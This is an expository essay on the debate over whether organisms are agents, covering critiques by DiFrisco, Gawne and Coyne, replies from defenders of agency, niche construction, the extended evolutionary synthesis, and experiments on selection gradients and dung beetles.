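Supporters of the perspective acknowledge that it is at an early stage. Erica Nadolski and Moczek wrote in 2023 that biologists who study the evolution of development were only beginning to apply it, and they set out its assumptions and predictions so that others could judge what it might add. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh note that researchers in several fields already take organisms' self-regulation into account without calling it agency, and they count the success of this work as support for their approach. That success suggests that self-regulation is worth studying, but also that biologists can study it without the concept of agency.

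## The reply that mechanism and selection leave agency nothing to explain

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne go further in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), arguing that biologists can already explain what organisms do by evolved mechanisms and that the concept of agency adds nothing.

### Adaptation or cognition

DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue against it with a dilemma about goals.

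An organism's goal-directedness, for instance in finding a mate, may simply be adaptation, which selection explains. Otherwise the organism must represent the goal in its mind, as a person does when trying to win a game of chess, and such a goal need not have anything to do with fitness. Representing goals this way is cognition, and DiFrisco and Gawne think only animals with complex nervous systems have it, perhaps very few of them. Yeast, ferns and mammals are all adapted, but on this view they share no other kind of goal-directedness that biologists have overlooked.

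To escape the dilemma, a defender of agency would have to find a mindless organism whose goals differ from those that selection explains, and show that the difference leads to new predictions. The insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets do not qualify, because past selection explains their mistake.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that selection explains less than this suggests. We can know that hunger is an adaptation without knowing which signals produce it, how the brain represents it or what an animal does about it. Adaptation also predicts little about a single encounter with prey. A hungry fox that sees a hare may run after it, judge it too far away or stay with her cubs, and we could call any of these adaptive. In Ball's view, evolution gives organisms goals just as it gives them eyes, and the goals are no less real for having evolved.

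Ball is right that an evolved goal can be a real one. But DiFrisco and Gawne never offered selection as the whole explanation. They leave how a trait works to the study of mechanisms, and a neuroscientist can investigate how hunger, distance and cubs affect the fox. Ball would need to show that something remains unexplained after that, and he doesn't think anything does. He believes that agency arises from these mechanisms, so he is defending the claim that agency is real, not that it needs a separate kind of explanation.

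### Is agency like melting?

Ball argues that the critics make a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation of what organisms do, when it is one of the things that biologists have to explain. He compares agency to a phase transition, such as ice melting when the jostling of its molecules overcomes the bonds between them. Someone could describe all those molecules without mentioning melting, but melting would still be real. Similarly, a hand is real even though it is made up of cells and their movements.

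This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that agency must be an illusion because mechanisms produce it, but it does not show that agency is as useful a concept as melting. Physicists can say at what temperature ice melts and how much heat a gram of it absorbs, and they use related ideas to explain why hot iron stops being magnetic, but nobody can yet say how much agency a hare has. Ball concedes in his essay for Quanta Magazine that biologists still lack a proper theory of agency.

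Sultan replies that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood the proposal. DiFrisco had suggested that some people exploit the ambiguity of "agency" to hint at a "quasi-spiritual reality". Sultan told Quanta Magazine that there is nothing "supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" in her approach, which treats agency as the outcome of natural processes.

That answers the suspicion about spirits, at least for Sultan's own work, but DiFrisco and Gawne had a reason for reading her as they did. They quote a passage in which she, Moczek and Walsh wrote that the "system as a whole, as it pursues its goals, modulates" its parts. If this passage only summarises many physical feedbacks, Sultan and her critics agree about how organisms work and disagree about whether the summary is useful. If the goal explains something that the feedbacks do not, as Walsh argues, DiFrisco and Gawne read the passage correctly.

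### Context and downward causation

Sultan, Moczek and Walsh looked beyond mechanisms for a more specific reason, which was that the same part of an organism often behaves differently in different surroundings. They argued that one must therefore explain the part by the system it belongs to. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that biologists deal with this simply by including more of the surroundings in the mechanism. For example, a stem cell can turn into one of several types of cell, and biologists can explain which type it becomes once they consider chemical signals from the neighbouring tissue as well as the cell's genes.

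Philosophers call the influence of a larger system on its own parts downward causation. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that mechanisms can include it, as in a case that physiologists have long understood in nerve cells.

1. Ion channels are proteins that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. When some of them open, sodium ions flow in.
2. The inflow changes the voltage across the membrane.
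3. The new voltage makes more channels open, so more sodium flows in, and an electrical impulse travels along the cell.

The voltage across a cell's membrane is a property of the whole cell, not of any one protein, yet it controls proteins that also control the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this loop in equations in 1952, and nobody has needed to add that the voltage is an agent. Similarly, the stiffness of a growing tissue can affect which genes are active in its cells, and those genes affect the stiffness.

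The critics are convincing here, and Ball accepts that downward causation is an ordinary part of biology and that some writers on agency at least appear to suggest otherwise. Defenders of agency can still use examples of downward causation against someone who thinks genes control everything, but DiFrisco and Gawne do not think that.

### Can a whole organism be a cause?

Agency is also supposed to involve self-determination, and DiFrisco and Gawne find it hard to say what the "self" is. A patient can take part in her own treatment because the treatment is distinct from her and doctors could carry it out without consulting her. An organism's development is not distinct from the organism in this way, so it is unclear what it would mean for the organism not to take part. Research also tends to trace what an animal does to parts of the animal. For example, a small group of neurons in the brain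 largely controls a mammal's daily rhythms.

Their main objection is that no experiment can test whether a whole cell, as opposed to its parts, makes itself divide. Biologists test whether one thing causes another by changing the first and seeing whether the second changes. They can warm a yeast cell, remove one of its proteins or block a signal, but each of these changes a property or a part of the cell. To test the whole cell as a cause, they would have to change the whole and leave every part as it was, which is impossible. Crushing the cell would affect nearly everything at once and reveal little about division.

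Potter and Mitchell had already argued that organisms are causes in *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022). Their first argument is that an organism's parts do not act alone. Biologists know the pathway by which *E. coli* swims towards food, from the receptor that detects a chemical to the flagellum that drives the cell. But the pathway's response also depends on the cell's metabolic state, and on temperature and acidity. The pathway looks like the sole cause only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant.

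This is a sensible warning about laboratory work, but it does not answer the objection, because DiFrisco and Gawne can add the metabolic state to the mechanism, as they added the signals around a stem cell. Even if many interacting parts cause an action, the whole organism need not be a further cause.

The second argument goes further. Suppose a neuron fires whenever it receives at least ten signals within a short time, no matter which neighbours send them. If neighbours 1 to 10 signal, it fires. It would also have fired if neighbours 11 to 20 had signalled instead, but not if only five had. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the cause is the larger pattern, in this case the number of signals within that time, because changing the details makes no difference unless it changes the pattern.

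Potter and Mitchell argue that the neuron responds to that pattern because the pattern means something to the animal, such as danger, and evolution or learning set up the response for that reason. Since selection acts on whether the whole animal survives, the danger is to the animal rather than to its neurons. On this account, an animal acts for reasons of its own, even if it is not conscious of them. They extend the point to bacteria, for which a food chemical means something good because approaching it helped their ancestors.

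The first step is sound, but the critics already accept it, because a nerve cell's voltage is also a larger pattern that many arrangements of ions can produce. The second step offers a distinct explanation, since "It ran because the shadow meant danger" includes information that a list of firing neurons does not. However, the shadow means danger to the animal because of selection and learning, so this explanation depends on the history that DiFrisco and Gawne appeal to and does not compete with it. Still, learning shows that selection alone rarely accounts for a particular goal. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food has a goal that no ancestor had, although selection favoured the capacity to learn it. DiFrisco and Gawne would explain the rest by the mechanism of learning.

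Potter and Mitchell also side with the critics about development. In a chapter they wrote together in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter 2025), they argue against the view that embryos purposefully direct their own growth. They point out that an embryo's adjustments can do harm, since a small disturbance sometimes sets off a series of compensating changes that ends in disease, as can happen in epilepsy. They also note that some genotypes develop more reliably than others, and that species that can develop different forms suited to different environments often have close relatives that cannot.

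Harmful adjustments alone would not prove that embryos lack goals, since a hare can try to escape and fail. The differences between genotypes and species are better evidence. They suggest that reliable development is an inherited trait that selection has shaped, which would explain why embryos cope well with common disturbances and badly with many others. Potter and Mitchell, who defend agency in behaviour, conclude that neither the genes nor the organism as a whole acts as an "executive controller" in the embryo. They therefore reject agency in development, where Walsh's account of evolution relies on it most.

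### A bacterium's choice of sugar

If organisms determine what they do, they presumably choose among possible actions. DiFrisco and Gawne propose that biologists should speak of multistability instead of choice in simple organisms. A system is multistable if it can settle into more than one state. Their example is the *lac* operon, a group of genes that lets *E. coli* live on lactose when its preferred sugar, glucose, runs short.

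1. Without lactose, a protein called the *lac* repressor sits on the DNA and keeps the genes almost entirely off.
2. When some lactose gets in, the cell converts a little of it into a related sugar, which binds to the repressor and makes it let go of the DNA.
3. If glucose is scarce, a second protein attaches nearby and helps the cell to read the genes.
4. The cell now makes an enzyme that splits lactose and a permease, a protein that brings more lactose in. The extra lactose keeps the repressor off the DNA.

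The feedback in the last step can give the cell two stable states. In a simplified model, let x be the amount of permease, in arbitrary units:

dx/dt = 2.5x²/(1 + x²) − x

The first term is the rate at which the cell makes permease, which rises as permease brings in lactose. The second is the rate at which the cell loses permease, mainly through dilution as it grows. The two rates balance when x is 0, 0.5 or 2. A cell that starts just below 0.5 loses permease faster than it makes it and falls to 0, while one that starts just above 0.5 climbs to 2. Two genetically identical cells in the same liquid can therefore end up in different states because of a small difference in their pasts.

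The equation predicts which bacterium will use lactose and which will not. Saying that one of them "chose" lactose doesn't help us predict this. Random variation can also push a cell across the threshold, so DiFrisco and Gawne can reject agency without claiming that genes determine everything a cell does. They add that non-living systems can be multistable too. A thin layer of liquid heated from below forms a pattern of circulating currents and can switch from one pattern to another, so it would be an agent if having several stable states were enough for agency.

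Switching to lactose helps to keep the bacterium alive, whereas the liquid gains nothing from its patterns. But this is a difference in benefit rather than in choosing, and selection explains why bacteria have a beneficial switch. Theorists of autonomy would trace the benefit to how the bacterium maintains itself today, though that explanation does not need agency as a further cause either.

### Flight and its precursors

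Some biologists argue that human agency evolved gradually, so simpler organisms must have it to a lesser degree. DiFrisco and Gawne compare this with flight, which birds have even though the wingless dinosaurs they gradually evolved from could not fly at all. Explaining how a complex trait arose requires saying what came before it, and calling the earlier stage a weaker form of the same trait does not do this.

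Ball accepts that precursors can lack a trait altogether, and writes that it would not help to call the first single-celled organisms multicellular "but in groups of 1". But he objects that the comparison with agency works only if agency requires something like conscious deliberation, and he sees no reason to define it that way. He cites Michael Levin and Daniel Dennett, who require only that an agent's structure let it use information to perform tasks, beginning with preserving itself. Bacteria fully meet this definition, so we don't have to infer their agency from ours.

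Ball overstates DiFrisco and Gawne's view when he writes that they reserve cognition for humans, since they allow that other animals with complex brains, such as primates, may have it. He is right that they cannot refute a broad definition by insisting on a narrow one. But here he is defending a use of the word "cognition". Like Ball, they believe that bacteria use information to stay alive, and the broad definition does not explain how bacteria do this.

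### Norms of reaction under a new name

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne is blunter in *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024), a post on his website Why Evolution Is True. He argues that Sultan, Moczek and Walsh have merely renamed norms of reaction. Cats grow thicker fur in winter because selection favoured cats that responded to cold this way, and he thinks adding that the cat has agency explains nothing more. He gives the same kind of explanation for a goat that loses its front legs and learns to walk on its hind ones. Its bones and muscles change to suit the new gait, he suggests, because injuries may have been common enough for selection to favour bodies that could adjust.

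Okasha makes a milder complaint, that "agency" often seems to mean only plasticity. If he is right, the claim that organisms have agency is true but not new. Coyne thinks the claim also does harm by hiding how such traits evolved.

A norm of reaction can include responses that are not agency. A plant's norm of reaction includes wilting in dry soil, which does not meet the 2022 definition of agency because the plant is not regulating itself. Coyne could answer that agency is then a name for the adaptive part of a norm of reaction, and that selection explains that part.

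That answer suits winter fur better than the goat, because Coyne offers no evidence that many ancestral goats survived without front legs. He is less certain about *Polypterus*, a fish with lungs whose skeleton changes when experimenters rear it on land. Why Evolution Is True says that its ancestors may have evolved a way of coping out of water, or that the change may result from the fish struggling to move rather than from an evolved response. Many defenders of agency have in mind exactly this kind of case, in which an animal copes with an unfamiliar problem by struggling. Even so, bones and muscles that respond to load could produce the changes in both the fish and the goat, and selection could have favoured that response for everyday reasons. Coyne says that a system that evolved to meet changes that could never have occurred would be worth discussing, but he knows of none.

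### The critics' challenge

DiFrisco and Gawne end by challenging defenders of agency to show what biologists can do with the concept that they could not do better without it. Biologists explain wound healing, for example, by the signalling molecules that take the tissue through clotting, inflammation, cell division and rebuilding. Adding that the organism has the goal of healing does not identify which molecule to block in an experiment, or explain why the process sometimes goes wrong and produces a tumour.

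Ball thinks this demand is misguided because one could make the same demand of the word "life". Molecular biologists can study each reaction in a cell without mentioning life, but they do not conclude that life is unreal. Others on his side take the challenge more seriously. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it was "a really key question", and Potter said the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to find ways to measure it. Fulda sets much the same test by requiring that explanations by goals be indispensable.

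One response is to define agency precisely enough to look for it. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) describe their theory as a "falsifiable, scale-explicit research program". They distinguish agency from autonomy and goal-directedness, and define it roughly as an organism changing its relation to its surroundings in anticipation of what is coming. Experimenters could look for anticipation. But a snowshoe hare that moults as the days shorten is also preparing for snow that has not yet fallen, and an evolved response to day length explains that. To answer the critics, the theory would have to predict something that explanations based on such mechanisms do not.

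Bourrat and Barron point out that explanations that appeal to goals can be shorter than step-by-step explanations, take less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works. These advantages would support treating organisms as if they had goals, whether or not they do. But such explanations can also omit crucial details and lead biologists to the wrong conclusion.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, answer the challenge most directly, by pointing to experiments. They argue that researchers made several discoveries because they thought of groups of cells as solving problems, and that knowing the cells' genes and proteins had not been enough. Researchers induced tissue to form an eye without directing each gene and cell involved, and a 24-hour treatment led to a year and a half of leg regrowth in a vertebrate. Levin and Resnik accept that such results always have a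 physical mechanism, but claim that the idea of goals prompted the experiments, not a mechanism worked out afterwards. They propose to judge the idea by how large a result experimenters can get and how simple an instruction they need to get it.

If their history is right, the idea of goals has partly done what DiFrisco and Gawne ask for, because it led people to try things they might not have tried. Their proposed measure is less persuasive. In the model of the *lac* operon, a brief push past 0.5 also sends the cell into a lasting new state, through feedback alone. Multistable systems can therefore be expected to produce large results from small signals, with or without goals. Levin and Resnik may not mind, since they say a system has a goal whenever tools based on goals help people predict and control it. But that standard applies to tissues and thermostats as well as to organisms. To show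 that agency explains something more, its defenders would need to use an organism's goal to predict an experimental result that a model of the organism's evolved feedbacks would get wrong.

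## Whether organisms direct their own evolution: standard and extended theory

Earthworms have lived on land for millions of years but still have the physiology of the freshwater animals they evolved from. They produce large amounts of dilute urine, for example, which on land puts them in danger of drying out. According to *Multiple routes to adaptation*, an article on a website about niche construction, they survive because they process the soil in ways that help them draw water from it. Organisms that come to suit their environment partly by changing it have some influence on their own evolution, whether or not they have goals. Biologists disagree about whether evolutionary theory already takes enough account of that influence.

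### Lewontin's equations

The geneticist Richard Lewontin put the idea into equations in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983), an essay that later became a chapter of his book with the ecologist Richard Levins. The essay criticises the view that organisms fit their environment as a key fits a lock. A lock exists before its key, but the essay argues that nobody can describe an animal's niche before the animal exists. Ecologists describe a bird's niche by what the bird eats, where it nests and how it courts. The stones under a tree are part of a thrush's environment, because thrushes break snail shells on them, but not part of a woodpecker's.

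In the view that Levins and Lewontin reject, change follows the equations

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

where O is the state of the organisms, E is the state of their environment and t is time. How fast the organisms evolve depends on what they are already like and on their environment. The environment can change too, as when an ice age begins, but only for reasons of its own. Levins and Lewontin put the organisms into the second equation as well:

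dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

A toy case shows the difference this makes. A scale runs from 0 for fresh water to 10 for dry soil. O, the condition that suits the worms' bodies, starts at 0, and E, the actual condition of the soil, starts at 10. In each generation, the worms evolve so that O moves a tenth of the way towards E. In one version E stays at 10, and in the other the worms' activity also moves E a tenth of the way towards O.

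| Generation | Soil fixed: O | Soil fixed: E | Soil changed by worms: O | Soil changed by worms: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| In the long run | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The worms end up suited to their soil either way, so a biologist could not tell from the final fit alone how it came about. If the worms changed the soil three times as fast as they evolved, worms and soil would meet at 2.5, and the worms would stay much like their freshwater ancestors.

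Organisms can also make their environment more demanding. Levins and Lewontin give the example of sea lions, which evolved from a land-dwelling carnivore. At first the water was only a marginal part of its life. Each small improvement in swimming made the water a larger part, which strengthened selection for swimming. In the toy case, E would move away from O. If it moved by a twentieth of the gap each generation, the two would meet at 20 instead of 10.

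Levins and Lewontin did not specify f and g, so their equations cannot show how much organisms matter. If a species barely affects its surroundings, both pairs of equations give nearly the same result. Their conclusion that organisms construct "every aspect of their environment" is also too strong, unless making something relevant counts as constructing it. A thrush makes stones relevant to its survival without altering them, and animals do not cause volcanic eruptions.

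### From changed surroundings to changed genes

Niche construction is the process by which organisms modify their own or one another's niches. The biologist John Odling-Smee and his colleagues defined a niche in 2003 as the sum of the selection pressures on a population, a definition Lewens quotes in *The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*. Their earlier paper, *Niche construction*, gives nests, burrows, webs, dams and the choice of a habitat as examples, so an animal can construct its niche just by moving. The changes need not help the organisms that make them. White pines in New England, for example, cast such deep shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, so hardwoods replace the pines.

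Constructive development is a similar idea about a single lifetime. The glossary entry *Adaptation (process)* defines it as the way an organism shapes its own development by responding to its surroundings and altering conditions inside and outside itself. Levins and Lewontin describe tropical vines whose leaves and stems take four different forms as the vines grow along the ground, start up a tree, reach high into it and hang from its branches. By growing, a vine changes the light, gravity and contact it meets, and these affect how it grows next.

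In behavioural drive, a new habit exposes animals to new selection, and their bodies evolve to suit the habit. The zoologist W. H. Thorpe argued in the 1960s that dark colouring would be useless to moths in sooty districts unless they chose dark places to sit. Ernst Mayr called behaviour a "pace maker" of evolution, as Svensson (2017) recalls in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*. Behaviour can also slow evolution. *Anolis* lizards in cold places look for warmer spots, which partly counteracts selection for cold tolerance.

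The Baldwin effect is named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

1. Some birds reach an island where the main food is hard-shelled nuts. None of them inherits a tendency to crack nuts, but some learn to do it.
2. The birds that learn survive, so the population lasts.
3. Mutations that make the skill easier to learn now give their carriers an advantage, and selection spreads them.
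4. After many generations, young birds crack nuts with hardly any practice.

Learning does not alter the genes that a bird passes on, so this is ordinary natural selection, not the inheritance of acquired skills. But selection favoured those mutations only because the birds were already cracking nuts. If the birds also evolved stronger bills, that would be an example of behavioural drive.

### What the extended synthesis adds

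In 2014 the journal *Nature* published both sides of the dispute under the title *Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?* Kevin Laland and colleagues answered "Yes, urgently". They described standard evolutionary theory as holding that new variation comes from random mutation, inheritance works through DNA, and natural selection is the only cause of adaptation. They proposed an extended evolutionary synthesis that gives a larger role to phenotypic plasticity, niche construction, non-genetic inheritance, and developmental bias, which is the tendency of development to produce some forms more readily than others. For example, one group of centipedes has over a thousand species, and all of them have an odd number of leg-bearing segments because of the way their segments develop. Laland and colleagues argue that standard theorists treat these four phenomena only as outcomes of evolution, when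 they are also causes.

Laland and colleagues illustrate the point with termites and volcanoes. Both change the conditions that organisms face, but eruptions are isolated events unrelated to what organisms do. Termites, influenced by past selection, repeatedly build and regulate their mounds in much the same way, and the mounds then affect future selection. Laland and colleagues conclude that organisms "co-direct their own evolution". In the termites' case, this means that building makes some evolutionary changes more likely than others, not that termites aim at an evolutionary result.

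A fuller statement followed in 2015, with the central claim that "developing organisms are not solely products, but also causes, of evolution" (quoted in Haddad 2024, *The Scope of Reciprocal Causation*). Laland, who now writes as Kevin Lala, and four co-authors developed the case in their 2024 book *Evolution Evolving*. They argue that species differ in how readily they evolve because they develop and behave differently, and that the evolutionary process itself therefore changes over time.

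Supporters of the extended synthesis disagree about how much of standard theory has to change. The Royal Society's *Redefining evolutionary biology* (2015) presents it as another way to think about evolution that does not replace the traditional one. Müller (2017), in *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary*, describes a framework whose "core logic" and predictions differ from those of standard theory.

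### The defence of standard theory

Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues answered *Nature*'s question with "No, all is well". They pointed out that Darwin devoted his last book, in 1881, to earthworms, partly because the worms thrive in soil they have altered. The group studies all four of Laland's topics and sees no need for a new synthesis to accommodate them. They consider natural selection, genetic drift, mutation, recombination and gene flow (the movement of genes between populations) the basic processes of evolution. They call the four topics "add-ons", which can alter evolution but are not essential to it.

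That is a weak reason for ranking them lower, because gene flow is on the list of basic processes and an isolated population evolves without it. Wray and Hoekstra's argument from evidence is better. Biologists have worked out the genetic basis of many adaptations, from the camouflage of deer mice to people's ability to digest milk as adults. By contrast, genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed an environmental trigger comes to develop without it, had few examples outside the laboratory. Laland and colleagues had written that the trait often comes first and the genes that stabilise it follow, so they need such examples to be common.

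Douglas Futuyma, one of Wray and Hoekstra's co-authors, defended the Modern Synthesis again at a Royal Society meeting in 2016. Zimmer reports in *Scientists seek to update evolution* that Futuyma argued the synthesis's founders were already discussing these subjects more than fifty years earlier. Phenotypic plasticity, for instance, fits easily into standard theory, because mutations can change a norm of reaction and mathematical models show when selection will favour the change.

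Svensson makes a similar argument about reciprocal causation. Ronald Fisher, a founder of the Modern Synthesis, included feedback in his explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. If daughters outnumber sons, the average son has more offspring than the average daughter, so parents that produce more sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common and lose their advantage. Predators and prey are another example, since each is part of the other's environment and evolves in response to the other.

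In the 2015 paper, Laland and colleagues conceded that biologists study such feedback, but objected that they mostly study direct interactions between organisms and leave out development. Svensson agrees that including development would be valuable, but he thinks researchers leave it out because feedback is hard enough to study in adults alone, not because they believe causes run only one way. Haddad concludes that reciprocal causation is compatible with both theories. In her view, they differ in the timescales they cover and in how finely they divide causes, with standard theorists focusing on populations and supporters of the extended synthesis on individual organisms.

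Standard theorists also have an account of what animals build. In 1982 Richard Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body, so that a beaver's dam is as much part of its phenotype as its tail. He limits this "extended phenotype" to effects that influence the success of the genes responsible for them. *The Extended Phenotype*, an article in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), gives his example of an architect's building, which does not qualify because its design makes the architect's gene variants no more or less likely to spread.

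Laland and Sterelny (2006) complain that standard theorists model only how dam-building benefits the genes behind it. A dam also creates a pond, which can change selection on many of a beaver's other genes. Dawkins's limit is sensible for deciding which structures are adaptations produced by selection on genes, but it does not show that other structures have no effect on evolution. A heated building is not part of its architect's extended phenotype, but if people lived in heated buildings for long enough, selection for cold tolerance would probably weaken.

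### Disputes of fact, of emphasis and about causes

Both sides agree that beavers build dams and that dams matter to evolution, so it can be hard to see what they disagree about. The philosopher Tim Lewens distinguishes empirical, historical and conceptual disputes, and shows that a biologist can side with Laland on one and with Wray on another.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often organisms inherit useful traits by means other than genes, and how many generations such inheritance lasts. More data can settle these questions.

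Other disagreements are about emphasis and depend on how one describes the history of the field. Discoveries about non-genetic inheritance count against standard theory if it is a set of assumptions from the 1940s, but if it is a growing collection of methods, they may show how well those methods work. Russell Bonduriansky and Troy Day argue that non-genetic inheritance is important in evolution, yet they are sceptical about the extended synthesis. They analyse such inheritance with the Price equation, a formula from the 1970s that describes how the average value of a trait changes between generations without assuming that inheritance works through DNA. *Evolving a Field* (2026) similarly treats the Modern Synthesis as an "ongoing synthesis".

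The most philosophical disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Thom Scott-Phillips and colleagues accept that niche construction affects evolution but deny that it is an evolutionary process. They class it with changes in the weather, which can also give rise to selection. Laland and colleagues reply that this view depends on counting only direct causes of changes in gene frequencies.

Lewens thinks both sides are wrong to rely on the difference between direct and indirect causes. For example, if Walsh is right that selection only sums up what happens in individual lives, then selection is not a direct cause either. Lewens also denies that selection is a force that the environment exerts on organisms. If females prefer males with long tails, those males have more young because of how their tails, the females' eyesight and both sexes' mating behaviour interact. It would be arbitrary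 to say that the influence runs only from the environment to the males.

This undermines a common argument for the extended synthesis, that niche construction adds a missing influence of organisms on their environments. Selection already involves influence in both directions. But Lewens does not side with Scott-Phillips. Runaway sexual selection, in which a preference and a showy trait reinforce each other, is a kind of natural selection, yet biologists treat it as a process in its own right because models of it explain otherwise puzzling traits. Lewens proposes judging niche construction by the same test. This is a good proposal because it replaces an argument about the word "process" with a question biologists can investigate.

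He also clears up part of the dispute about whether selection alone explains adaptation. Selection explains why dark peppered moths replaced pale ones in some woods. It may not explain why the moths evolved camouflage instead of the ability to squirt noxious chemicals at birds. That probably depends more on how easily moths can develop each defence. Someone can accept that selection underlies every adaptation and still think that development helps determine which adaptations evolve.

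Laland and colleagues also make the stronger claim that some adaptive traits arise without selection for them. Learning is an uncontroversial example. An animal may discover how to fend off a predator its species has never met, and its young may copy the behavior. The two sides disagree about whether other developmental processes work the same way.

### Feedback without agency, and agency without feedback

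One can accept Laland and colleagues' whole account of reciprocal causation and still deny that organisms are literally agents. White pines change which trees can grow beneath them, but we can explain this without supposing that they try to. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio requires only that parents differ in how many sons they produce. In the toy example, the two numbers converge even though the earthworms have no goals.

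Many niche construction theorists believe that organisms are agents. *The agency of organisms* describes organisms as "purposive", but only in the sense that they engage in goal-directed activities, such as foraging and courtship, which themselves evolved. It also argues that past selection doesn't fully explain what organisms do, because development and learning matter too. DiFrisco and Gawne could agree, since they leave development and learning to the study of mechanisms. Evidence that a species changes the selection pressures it faces is therefore not enough to show that its members are agents.

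Organisms could also be agents without affecting their environment. Levins and Lewontin describe Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which giraffes acquired long necks by stretching towards the treetops and passed the change on to their young. In this theory, the environment prompted the change, but the giraffes brought it about through will and striving. Lamarck was wrong about inheritance, but his theory is consistent, and it does not require the giraffes to have any effect on the trees. They would be agents even if their environment changed only by itself. Similarly, the goat that learned to walk on its hind legs may have had no effect on the evolution of goats, even if it was literally trying to walk.

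Animals that regularly act on goals probably do usually change the selection they face. If choosing where to live counts as niche construction, for example, a species whose members habitually seek shade has changed the selection it faces. Walsh goes further and makes reciprocal causation between organisms and their environments part of his agent theory of evolution. Anyone who accepts that theory must therefore accept reciprocal causation, but someone who holds only that organisms are agents need not.

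Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, supports the agential perspective but warns against giving organism and environment equal roles in explanation. That would remove the interactional asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require, in which the agent is the active side. Lewontin's equations do not require this asymmetry. In the version of the toy case where both numbers end at 5, each moves a tenth of the way towards the other. Swapping the letters O and E would leave this rule unchanged, so it gives no basis for identifying the worms rather than the soil as the agent.

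## Experiments on plasticity and niche construction

In the toy earthworm example, worms that changed the soil to suit them better evolved less than worms whose soil stayed fixed. If real organisms follow the same pattern, natural selection should be weaker and vary less from year to year where organisms control the conditions they live in. In *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions against published measurements of selection in the wild.

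### Selection in nests and burrows

Biologists measure selection on a trait by its selection gradient. They record traits such as leg length in many individuals, find out how well each one survives or reproduces, and fit an equation such as

w = 1 + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here w is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average, z₁ and z₂ are two of its traits, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and β₁ and β₂ are the gradients. If β₁ is 0.2, an individual one standard deviation above the mean in the first trait has a fitness 20 per cent above average, other things being equal. The further a gradient is from zero, the stronger the selection on that trait.

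Clark and colleagues collected 1,230 selection gradients from 34 studies of 31 species. Two of them, working separately and without seeing the values, judged where the selection on each trait mainly came from. They called a source constructed if organisms had built or chosen the relevant conditions and kept them within bounds, as birds do with a nest. They classified other sources as non-constructed or mixed. The two nearly always agreed.

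Studies that covered several years supplied 1,045 of the gradients. Among these, selection varied much less from year to year where organisms had constructed at least part of its source. This held for physical structures, for choices such as where to live, and for cases where a different species had done the constructing, as when mites live in a bird's nest. Selection from constructed sources was also modestly but consistently weaker. The results for variation between places were less clear, and the pattern reversed when Clark and colleagues looked only at studies that included both constructed and unconstructed sources. Overall, organisms' activities seem to have affected the strength of selection more than its direction.

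This evidence is limited. Only 119 of the gradients had purely constructed sources, and they came from five studies. The analysis of year-to-year variation included only 48 such gradients, from three studies of three species. Most of the classifications also relied on the original researchers' beliefs about what was causing the selection. Clark and colleagues call their analysis "provisional rather than definitive", although the result for year-to-year variation rarely changed when they deliberately misclassified a random tenth of the data.

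Their definition also counted a source as constructed only if organisms regulated it consistently, so it is not very surprising that selection from these sources was steadier. Chicks in a nest with stable conditions could still face varying selection, so the finding is not true by definition. But it applies to organisms that keep conditions stable, not to everything organisms do to their surroundings.

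A standard theorist could have made the same predictions, since Clark and colleagues derived them from the assumption that past selection had shaped activities such as nest-building to keep conditions suitable. They also trace the idea to a 1949 suggestion that reptiles' behaviour shields them from selection. Still, Laland argues in *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* that the result helps to show that the conditions organisms create differ in important ways from other conditions. That is a fair reply to Scott-Phillips and colleagues, who classed niche construction with changes in the weather. It leaves open whether niche construction steers evolution in particular directions, and Clark and colleagues say they have not proved that it does.

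Niche construction theorists also predict that selection should often become stronger when organisms change their surroundings in new ways. Clark and colleagues found only eight selection gradients for such changes, too few to test the prediction. Humans control their surroundings to an extraordinary degree, yet they have recently been under strong selection, perhaps because protecting some traits from selection exposes others to it.

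This work partly meets the critics' demand for productive research, but the credit belongs to niche construction theory rather than the concept of agency. The coders had to decide only whether organisms regulated a condition, not whether the organisms had regulating it as a goal.

### Beetle larvae that rework their food

In *Evidence of developmental niche construction in dung beetles*, Schwab, Casasa and Moczek (2017) created laboratory conditions in which beetles lost their ability to change their surroundings. Comparing different traits in different species cannot show how that loss would affect the same animals. Female *Onthophagus* beetles bury a ball of dung and lay an egg in it. The larva grows up inside the ball, where it chews the dung, excretes into it and eats the mixture again.

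Schwab and colleagues put larvae of three dung beetle species into artificial dung balls and divided them into two groups, each with about 30 to 40 larvae of each species. They moved one group into fresh dung every 48 hours, so that these larvae repeatedly lost the changes they had made to their dung. They lifted the other larvae out for three seconds and put them back, to disturb both groups equally. In *O. taurus*, the larvae that kept their own dung reached a peak weight 25 per cent higher than the ones that were moved. The difference was 16 per cent in *O. gazella* and was not statistically significant in *O. sagittarius*.

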